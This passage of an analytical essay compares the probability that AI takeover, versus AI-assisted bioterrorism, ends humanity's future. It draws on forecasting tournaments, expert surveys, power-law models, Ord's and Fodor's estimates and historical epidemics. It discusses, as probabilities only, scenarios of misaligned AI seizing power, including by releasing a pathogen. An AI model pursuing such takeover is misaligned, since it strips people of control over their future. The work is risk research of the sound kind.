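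Even so, the figures bear on the comparison between Righetti and Carlsmith, where the break-even value of k was about 12%. From 1% of humanity dead to extinction, the superforecasters' ratio is 0.25% and the biorisk experts' is just under 10%. Both are below 12%, even though they start from 80 million deaths, roughly thirty times the 2.5 million in Righetti's central epidemic. The smaller epidemic should be less likely to end in extinction. To get k above 12%, someone who accepts the experts' figures would have to add a good deal for unrecoverable collapse, which the tournament's extinction question leaves out.

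Whether nuclear war or AI ranks higher does depend on the level of harm. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. This reversal is more reliable than the one from 2008, because it comes from one group that spent months on the subject rather than from questionnaires at a conference. LeCun has remarked that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The superforecasters' estimates support him on catastrophe but not on extinction.

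The superforecasters also rated nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, which surprised readers of the announcement. Toby Ord had put the existential risk from nuclear war at a thirtieth of that from engineered pandemics, so even the order of the dangers is uncertain when the probabilities are this small. One reader of the written arguments thought that the forecasters had considered the right things but that their nuclear figure was much too high.

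For AI, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk depends on the date. Superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and of extinction at 0.0001%, a ratio of 1%. For 2100, the ratio was 18%. Presumably they expected later systems to be more capable of turning a catastrophe into extinction. A single continuation probability for AI would hide this difference. There is less reason to expect such a change for a natural disease.

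The 18% figure is probably too low as a continuation probability for takeover. Participants argued against extinction partly on the grounds that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Even if some people would survive for these reasons, that is no reason to think they would have any say in their future. One reader asked what the forecasters would have said about permanent loss of control, and the reply was that extinction and catastrophe were probably easier to define precisely.

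### Weaknesses in the tournament figures

The most alarming finding about method came from a separate survey of the public. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and shown different examples. An institute employee told readers that the effect was likely smaller for superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities, and for the experts, who mostly had views already. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it. Framing matters for a ratio because it can distort very small probabilities the most, and extinction is always the smaller of the two numbers.

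Sampling may have pushed the experts' figures up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were an unusual subset. The institute says that it recruited some experts through organisations working on existential risk, and that they don't represent their fields.

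Some participants complained about the quality of the other side's forecasts. One remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and hoped the organisers had removed them. Someone who makes that mistake could also give a higher probability to reaching a greater level of harm than a lesser one, which would make the ratio between the two probabilities meaningless.

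The two groups' forecasting records don't show whose ratio to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. But participants' accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

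The AI figures are out of date because forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters said at the time that they would more than quadruple their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI if they knew human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, an assumption that looks much more plausible in 2026.

The last problem is that the tournament sorted dangers by what kills people (AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons), whereas takeover and misuse differ in who is trying to do harm. If a misaligned AI released a virus to seize power, that would count as takeover, but a forecaster could reasonably have put it under engineered pathogens.

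Williams noticed a sign that this may have happened. The biorisk experts' median forecast was zero biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or by anyone else. Superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks in total. Yet the experts gave a much higher probability than the superforecasters did that a pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or that they had in mind a route that the questions on attacks didn't cover, such as deliberate release by an AI. If the second explanation is right, some of the experts' 1% probability of extinction comes from AI takeover, and their ratio of 33% is weaker evidence about human attackers than it seems.

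### A wider endpoint and a longer horizon

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

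The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. When they then answered a broader question, about AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%.

So a gap of about 20 percentage points became a gap of 10, and a ratio of more than 150 to 1 became one of 4 to 3. The sceptics also thought AI might well turn out badly, but they thought the bad outcomes were further away, less complete, or both. Because the question changed both the period and the outcome, the medians can't show how much each contributed. Answers to another question suggest that time mattered a lot. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically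 important mental work by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The agreement on 30 to 40% covers outcomes ranging from very bad to permanent, so it would be a mistake to report it as agreement on the size of existential risk from AI. Humanity might recover from a major fall in population, and a long period of misery might end.

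The study also defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than usual. It counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. Permanent AI rule over billions of reasonably comfortable people would not count, so the omission matters more for takeover than for other dangers. The researchers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but they couldn't find workable criteria for a permanent dystopia, and their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would capture enough of the risk.

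For all the work that went into it, the project can't supply k, because nobody asked these 22 people the same questions about epidemics.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts are better than these in most ways, and several assume AI systems much closer to current ones. But their questions stop at a lower level of harm. No forecast from 2025 or 2026 appears to include one group's estimates for both AI takeover and AI-enabled attacks at several levels of harm, up to a permanent outcome.

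Most studies of AI-enabled epidemics use only one threshold of harm. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the baseline probability at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that large language models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Righetti's comparable figures were 0.15% and 1%, for an epidemic with a tenth as many deaths. A higher threshold should give a lower probability, so something else must explain the institute's higher figures, perhaps that "human-caused" covers much more than Righetti's lone attackers and very small groups. Neither study forecasts how the epidemic would develop beyond its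 threshold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes later forecasts of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. At the value of a life that Righetti used, 100,000 deaths are roughly equivalent to $1 trillion in damage, which is also Carlsmith's threshold in premise 4. Forecasts of AI failures at the same two thresholds would allow a fair comparison at the lower level of harm.

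The largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and showed them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. For misaligned AI, the chance was about 17% without those efforts and 9% with them.

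The comparison puts misuse slightly ahead, but it doesn't separate global catastrophes by size. The top level starts at 1 million deaths and has no upper limit, so "more than 1 million deaths" and "existential threat to humanity" fall in the same category, along with $100 billion in financial losses and a permanent authoritarian regime. The other four levels cover only harms smaller than a global catastrophe.

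The money threshold widens the catastrophic category further. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count the same as extinction. That probably explains why all 24 risks, including toxic content and unequal performance across groups, received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also note that forecasting tournaments, using a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

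The two risks also had different raters, because experts rated only the areas they knew. Of these experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misaligned AI. The difference between 21% and 17% is small enough that this alone could explain it.

The institute's regular panel comes closest to a forecast at two clearly separate levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The higher level was an AI-related catastrophe on the tournament's definition. For that, the median expert gave these figures, depending on how fast AI advances up to 2030:

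| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without an assumption about speed, the experts' figure for 2050 is 2%. Dividing that by 62% gives a rough estimate that about 3% of futures with a serious AI accident or attack also contain a catastrophe. This doesn't mean that the first event would cause the second, as they might be separate events decades apart. The lower threshold also pairs two very different amounts of harm, since 50 deaths is the toll of a bad coach crash, while $100 billion is a far larger loss. Some participants thought that a warning event would bring protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a lesser disaster makes the greater one less likely.

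The panel calculated one ratio correctly. It asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause and from AI, worked out AI's share for each expert, and then took the median, which was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. The same calculation for extinction and catastrophe would avoid the problem with Anna, Ben and Carla, but the published results include no forecast for extinction or disempowerment. They also don't separate takeover from misuse. Participants expected the smaller events to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which could count as either takeover or misuse.

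Even specialists compare forecasts that have different endpoints. To show how widely estimates vary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction, beside the experts' forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for the death of a tenth of humanity. If that description is right, the disagreement is larger than the figures suggest, because Amodei gave a higher probability to a much worse outcome. If he meant only the "catastrophic outcome" that Axios reported, nobody can tell how large the disagreement is.

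That article announced a new dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the chance of AI catastrophes, biological risks and cyber risks every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) points out that models can answer for many dates and levels of severity without getting tired. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad because three rounds of questions were already a heavy load for the people answering. A full set of forecasts for takeover and misuse at every level would be heavier.

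It is unclear how well AI models would estimate the continuation probability, which is a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one thing is if another happens. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He thinks it is still open how far that skill carries over to other kinds of forecast, and conditional forecasts are the first kind he lists.

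## Models of the step from attack to extinction

Surveys ask people to guess how likely a deadly epidemic is to end in extinction. A model might estimate this better if it could use measured quantities, such as how often attacks happen and how many people they kill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried this for biological weapons in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, making one estimate from a survey, one from laboratory research, and one from the statistics of past attacks and wars.

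They wanted to show that preventing extinction is worth the money even if extinction is very unlikely, so they tended to guess low where they had to guess. Carlsmith's 5% for takeover was a central estimate, so comparing it with a deliberately low figure for misuse understates the risk of misuse relative to takeover.

### A survey and a laboratory

The survey estimate is 2%, the median answer of participants in the 2008 Oxford survey for extinction by an engineered pandemic, so it has no separate step from attack to extinction to examine. The low end of the paper's range of 0.05% to 2% is the participants' answer for natural pandemics, so it isn't a cautious estimate of the risk from weapons.

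The laboratory estimate starts from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly to study it. In 2015 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Gryphon rated deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of this research happens in the United States. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a global pandemic each year.

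Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a single number for everything after that. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, which puts the yearly risk between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million. They called the number "somewhat arbitrary" but thought it was, if anything, far too low, because it had to cover cases such as a civilisation that never recovers.

Gryphon's assessment couldn't have supplied a better model of the step to extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, points out that the assessment never mentions existential risk in its thousand pages, and that its largest death toll is 80 million. The detailed part of the laboratory estimate therefore goes only as far as a very bad pandemic.

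The laboratory estimate may also miss most of the risk. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, Snyder-Beattie, who by 2025 was head of biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy, now attributes to accidents by well-meaning scientists only about 5% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a substantial share of humanity, leaving aside AI systems as attackers. He argues that gain-of-function researchers imitate what nature might produce, so their pathogens couldn't do much more damage than a natural pandemic.

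### Extending a curve to five billion deaths

The third method relies on a statistical pattern called a power law. In terrorism and war, small events are common and large ones are rare, and the drop in frequency is fairly regular. Each time the death toll rises by a given factor, the number of events falls by another fixed factor, no matter how large the events already are. In the version that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, the share of attacks that kill at least N people is

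N^(−a)

where a is a constant estimated from past events. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, earlier research had put a at about 0.5, so the share is one divided by the square root of N.

| Deaths | Share of attacks that kill at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | all |
| 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 71,000 |

Assuming one attack a year, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated a yearly chance of about 14 in a million that an attack would kill more than five billion people, about two-thirds of humanity in 2017. They then assumed that 10% of attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, through the breakdown of society or something similar, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

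With a at 0.41 for war, about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war starts roughly every two years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that biological weapons would cause the deaths in 10% of such wars, and that 10% of those wars would end in extinction. The yearly risk is therefore 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 5 in ten million.

Small changes in *a* have large effects this far from the data. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.41 makes an event with 5 billion deaths more than seven times as common, and raising it to 0.6 makes one about one-ninth as common. The choice of curve matters too. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years for deaths in conflict, instead of assuming a power law. In the worst of those years, conflict killed only 0.63% of humanity, so using any of the curves to describe a year that kills two-thirds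 means extrapolating about a hundredfold.

The formula fits bioterrorism badly even for small attacks. It implies that every attack kills someone and that one in ten kills at least 100 people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, so about four should have killed 100 or more. Only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the assumed attack rate, and therefore the estimate for terrorism, about fortyfold.

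The paper itself calls this method "naive". One weakness is that it extrapolates to deaths from a pattern in casualties, which include the injured. The paper's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is the work of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that injured thousands of people with nerve gas but killed 22. A contagious disease, unlike nerve gas, also spreads from one victim to the next, so its death toll may follow quite a different pattern.

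### The estimates over one century

The survey covers the period to 2100, and the other estimates are yearly. Because the yearly probabilities are so small, multiplying them by 100 gives approximately the risk over a century.

| Estimate | Event before the last step | Chance that the event is existential | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | none | no separate figure | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
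| Laboratory | global pandemic | 1 in 10,000 (assumed) | 0.00016% to 0.008%, or 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law, terrorism | attack with over 5 billion deaths | 1 in 10 (assumed) | 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law, war | biological war with over 5 billion deaths | 1 in 10 (assumed) | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

The survey's 2% is 12,500 times the bottom of the laboratory range. Terrorism and war are separate dangers, so the two power-law figures can be added to give 0.019%. The survey figure is about 100 times that total.

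The assumed chances differ by a factor of 1,000, but they apply to very different events. Gryphon modelled laboratory outbreaks of influenza that killed between 4 million and 80 million people, and other researchers have suggested that a modified virus might kill up to a billion. The power-law estimates start from more than 5 billion deaths. A disaster that has killed two-thirds of humanity should be much more likely to lead to extinction, so a large gap makes sense.

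The power law gives a rough check on the size of the gap. It implies that 2.8% of attacks that kill at least 4 million people kill at least 5 billion. If a tenth of those end in extinction, the chance that an attack that kills at least 4 million leads to extinction is 0.28%. For attacks that kill at least 80 million, it is 1.3%. These chances are 28 and 126 times the laboratory estimate of 1 in 10,000. Pandemics may not follow the same curve as attacks, but if they do, 1 in 10,000 is far too low.

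The 10% chance of extinction that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed may also be too low. They applied it to an event that kills five billion people, while the 2008 medians imply about 20% for an engineered pandemic that kills one billion.

Even so, the curve gives a very small continuation probability, k, for the epidemics in Righetti's model, which start at 10,000 deaths. The curve implies that only 0.14% of attacks that reach 10,000 deaths go on to kill 5 billion, and the assumed 10% chance of the last step brings k down to 0.014%. Misuse would need a k of about 12% to match Carlsmith's takeover estimate. Even if the last step were certain, k would be only 0.14%, so the shape of the curve matters much more here than the guess about the last step. If the curve is wrong for engineered diseases, or if a pandemic with a billion deaths could permanently end civilisation, k could be far higher.

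The endpoints in the table differ slightly. The survey question was about extinction. The 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory estimate also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, while the 10% in the power-law estimates covers only extinction, including extinction that follows a collapse. Correcting for these differences would probably have little effect on a gap of four orders of magnitude.

### Ord's estimates

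In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. Both figures estimate the chance of a permanent outcome, so they can be compared directly, without k. By his estimates, takeover is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to destroy humanity's future.

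Ord's 1 in 30 includes state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents, so AI-assisted attackers account for only part of it. On his view, the risk from takeover must therefore be more than three times the risk from AI-assisted misuse.

Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics covers every permanent catastrophe, including those humanity survives, so reading it as a probability of extinction makes him seem more pessimistic about survival than he is. The two are easy to confuse. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Koehler asked Ord why engineered pandemics had a so much higher chance of "causing extinction" than natural ones.

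Ord told Koehler that the difference was intent. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing the host helps them only if it helps them spread. Someone who designs a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible, and a few groups might even want to kill everyone. Like Snyder-Beattie, Ord thought gain-of-function research contributed little to the existential risk, since an escaped virus would still be quite similar to a wild one.

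For AI, Ord gave a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The second factor includes the step to permanence, though he doesn't derive the 20% from anything more basic. He published no such factors for engineered pandemics, so nobody can work out how likely he thought a catastrophe was or what k he had in mind.

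*Critical review of The Precipice* (Fodor, 2020) objects to exactly this and gives explicit chains for both dangers. For extinction by an engineered pandemic within a century, Fodor multiplies five conditional probabilities:

- 1% that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible
- 10% that people become able to make it
- 20% that someone makes and releases it
- 10% that public health measures fail in every major country
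- 10% that medicine fails to produce a remedy in time

Fodor's estimates for an engineered pandemic multiply to a 2 in a million chance of a permanent outcome. For AI, Fodor gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives, then 10% each that it gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it either causes extinction or keeps control for good. These multiply to 5 in 10,000, so on these estimates a permanent outcome is 250 times as likely from AI takeover as from an engineered pandemic.

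Fodor cautions against taking the numbers very seriously. The pandemic estimate is low mainly because it includes a 1% chance that such a pathogen can exist, and anyone certain that it can would get a product a hundred times higher. The endpoints also differ, because the pandemic chain counts only extinction while the AI chain also counts lasting domination.

The estimate for the AI chain depends just as much on how the chain is structured. One commenter used different values for Fodor's four steps and got about 1%. When the commenter considered many AI systems acting together, instead of one system powerful enough to take over alone, the estimate rose to about 8%.

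### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

Thorstad thinks Ord's figures for pandemics are much too high, and argues that nothing in *The Precipice* supports the leap from a terrible pandemic to an existential one. Ord describes escapes from high-security laboratories and concludes that they aren't safe enough for research on pathogens that could cause another 1918 influenza or worse. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks a pandemic like that of 1918 has a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity's prospects. Evidence of laboratory leaks raises the estimated probability of a catastrophe, but it can't be used to estimate k.

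Ord also points to people with a motive to destroy humanity, chiefly Aum Shinrikyo, and asks what will happen when biotechnology is so widely available that such a group can cause a global pandemic. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. He adds that even if it did, Ord still needs to show that biotechnology will give such groups the means.

Thorstad is less convincing on state programmes. Ord describes the size of the Soviet programme, which had 9,000 scientists and tonnes of stockpiled pathogens, and Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out how little it achieved. Thorstad quotes an expert who says the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. That is a reason to doubt that even a large programme can design pathogens to order. But an army wants a weapon it can control, and a disease that spread everywhere would be useless in battle but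 still a danger to humanity.

Thorstad also notes that even the highest published estimate from a power law is orders of magnitude below Ord's. He is right about the numbers, since Ord's 1 in 30 is about 175 times the sum of the two power-law estimates. But he goes too far if he wants the gap to count against Ord, because he also thinks that Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave little credible support for their figures, and an estimate with little support can't show that another one is wrong.

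One reply to Thorstad is that the past is a poor guide to future technology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that could let many more people build advanced weapons. Similarly, a reader of Thorstad's post points out that Ord's estimate runs to about 2120, and argues that studies of amateur biology in 2023 can't show how dangerous it will be in 2085.

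AI strengthens this reply. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, expects language models to widen access to biological weapons faster than other advances already were, although he gives no new probability. But defences are advancing too. Another reader mentions vaccines and protective equipment, and Fodor argues that far more people work on preventing disease than on causing it. The reply shows that the risk could be higher than the power-law estimate, but not how much higher.

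When Wiblin interviewed Snyder-Beattie in August 2025, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would "threaten human survival" at 1% to 3%, at least 50 times the combined power-law estimate from his own historical models of 2017. Minutes later he used the same figure for extinction. These are different endpoints, because people can survive a catastrophe that threatens their survival. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports researchers' estimates of the chance of biological extinction within a century, which range from just over 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so the highest is similar to his.

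A second reply is that deep uncertainty does not justify a near-zero estimate. Suppose a model gives a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and you are 90% sure that the model is sound. If it isn't, you think the risk is 1 in 100. Your overall estimate should be about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the model is wrong. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue more generally that when a risk looks extremely small, more uncertainty usually means more risk.

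The difficulty is justifying the 10% and the 1 in 100. Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), criticises people who give bold claims a substantial probability without new evidence and then rest their argument on the high stakes. Anyone can invent claims about the future with enormous stakes, and most of these claims must be extremely unlikely because they contradict one another. Thorstad was criticising the wider case for caring about the far future, and in particular the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough. Yetter-Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were only illustrations.

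How strongly this applies to k depends on where the chain starts. A society that has lost two-thirds of its people might well collapse, so a near-zero chance of a permanent outcome after 5 billion deaths would need its own justification. An epidemic that kills 10,000 people gives no comparable reason for worry, so a very low default is sensible in that case unless someone can show how the harm would grow.

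The remaining reply is that existential risk includes more than extinction. Thorstad quotes Ord's view that most of the existential risk from natural pandemics comes from a permanent collapse of civilisation. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie says something similar about biological risk as a whole. He has come to think that even exotic biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that most of the existential risk is indirect, such as from a plague that leaves too few people to rebuild industry. So proof that some people would survive any pandemic would not refute Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Thorstad answers that Ord would have to argue for permanent collapse as well as name it. That is fair, because Ord gives little reason to expect a collapse that is both global and permanent.

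In another of Snyder-Beattie's indirect routes, an AI uses biological weapons to take over. He finds the routes that involve AI takeover especially hard to rule out. The biological risk from those routes counts as takeover, not misuse.

Thorstad shows that nobody has derived 1 in 30, or any other value for the last step, from evidence, while the replies show that a low estimate based on past attacks can't rule out a much higher risk. Neither side can determine k, and Ord's 20% for losing control to AI is no better supported, so a fair comparison has to be equally sceptical about both dangers. Ord's figures make takeover three times as likely as engineered pandemics to end in a permanent outcome, and Fodor's make it 250 times as likely. Combining Ord's AI figure with the pandemic figure from the top of the laboratory range would give a ratio of 1,250, mostly because the first is a best guess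 and the second is deliberately low.

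## The record of disease, isolated survivors and recovery

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used one assumed number to cover every step of the misuse chain between a terrible epidemic and the end of humanity's prospects. History offers some evidence on each step. The disease has to kill a large share of people across most of the world. Then it has to reach people in isolated places, or do so much damage that the survivors never rebuild.

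### How much of a population disease can kill

| Epidemic | Population | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, first outbreak (541–542) | World | about 3% |
| Black Death (1335–1355) | World | about 10% |
| Black Death | Europe | more than 25% |
| Diseases that European colonists brought (15th and 16th centuries) | Indigenous peoples of the Americas | about 90% |
| The same diseases, worst single group | Western Abenaki | 98% |
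| 1918 influenza | World | 1% to 5% |

The world figures for the two plagues come from 80,000 Hours. The figures for 1918 and for the Americas as a whole come from *Extinction of the human species*, and the other two come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie. All are rough. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that the Plague of Justinian killed 25 million people, over 10% of humanity, while 80,000 Hours estimates 6 million deaths in the first outbreak.

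The Black Death killed at least 10% of the world's population, the share forecasters use to define a global catastrophe, but over about twenty years rather than the five their definition allows. According to 80,000 Hours, none of the worst known plagues destabilised civilisation worldwide. The epidemic in Righetti's central case would kill 2.5 million people, about 0.03% of those now alive. Industrial society continued after the 1918 influenza, which killed at least thirty times that share of the world's population at the time.

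In the Americas, the heaviest losses came where several diseases arrived together among people with no immunity to any of them. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population that way and the Quiripi-Unquachog 95%. An engineered disease that was new to everyone would find the whole world without immunity, so a global loss on that scale is conceivable. But it took a succession of epidemics to kill 90% of the continent's people, and colonists were seizing land and breaking up societies throughout. The survivors lost control of their future mainly to the colonists. After a worldwide epidemic, there would be no outside group to conquer the survivors unless AI systems did so, and that outcome would count under the takeover chain.

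Death rates also depend on the society a disease enters. *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* compares island populations and finds that influenza killed 16% of people in Nauru but 0.5% in Hawaii. On Saipan it killed 12% of Chamorros but only 0.4% of Caroline Islanders. Measles could kill up to a quarter of an island's people when it first arrived. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* attributes this partly to so many adults falling ill at once that few could nurse the sick. A modern epidemic could raise its own death rate in the same way if it left hospitals without staff.

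Evolution may limit how deadly natural diseases become, because a pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to reach another. Since severity and spread often trade off in this way, Millett and Snyder-Beattie think nature is unlikely to produce a disease that is extreme in both. A designed disease could start outside that limit, and natural selection might act on it too late to help.

Disease sometimes wipes out a whole species. It contributed to 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008, often presumably alongside other causes. Most of the victims that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention were amphibians. The only mammal was a species of rat that lived only on Christmas Island, so it had no distant population that could escape the disease. The 3.7% is a share of extinctions, whereas the continuation probability k for extinction would be the share of epidemics that end in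 one. That share must be far smaller, because animals have epidemics all the time and few species vanish.

### People out of reach

In 1918, influenza spread by ship to almost every part of the South Pacific. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) identifies only one area with no reported arrival by 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa Islands of Fiji.

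Four places kept influenza out for months or years by quarantining everyone on arriving ships for several days. The disease did not reach American Samoa until 1920, when it caused no recorded deaths among about 8,000 people. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost 19% to 22% of its population, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in that pandemic. Tasmania delayed the disease until August 1919 and New Caledonia until July 1921.

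Influenza still reached places with partial quarantines. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who had no symptoms. Alaska had warning in early October 1918, but a health officer at Cape Nome lifted the quarantine on a steamship early because nobody aboard seemed ill. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* traces the first death there to that decision.

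Air travel has since made islands much less isolated. By 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* called timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. That proved too pessimistic, as most Pacific islands closed their borders quickly when Covid-19 appeared.

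Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared excess mortality (deaths above what earlier trends would predict) in 193 countries and similar jurisdictions over 2020 and 2021. Islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Five jurisdictions (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, and on average they had slightly fewer deaths than expected. The link between border closures and lower mortality weakened once the researchers adjusted for corruption, so good government may explain part of it.

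Quarantine failed several times in Australia and New Zealand, and each time the two countries could fall back on testing, tracing and lockdowns. Countries might not be able to recover from as many failures if a disease were deadlier and more contagious. But people would probably take more care to avoid a disease that killed half of those it infected.

A refuge does not have to be remote. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), China and Western Australia both worked as refuges for the first two years of Covid-19. China has long land borders and more than a billion people.

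Researchers have also studied which islands would be the best refuges from a worse pandemic. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states by location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. They left open how quickly each country could close its borders once a threat appeared elsewhere, which may matter more than anything they measured. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) used 14 indices and gave the same three countries scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58 out of 1. These scores compare islands with one another and aren't probabilities of survival. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, add that birds can carry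 some diseases across any border.

If Australia alone held out, an epidemic could not cause extinction. It would also be unlikely to cause unrecoverable collapse, because a modern country of more than 25 million people would still have its universities, farms and mines. However, Australia would lose its foreign suppliers. Island countries did not face this problem during Covid-19, because they could still trade with a functioning outside world.

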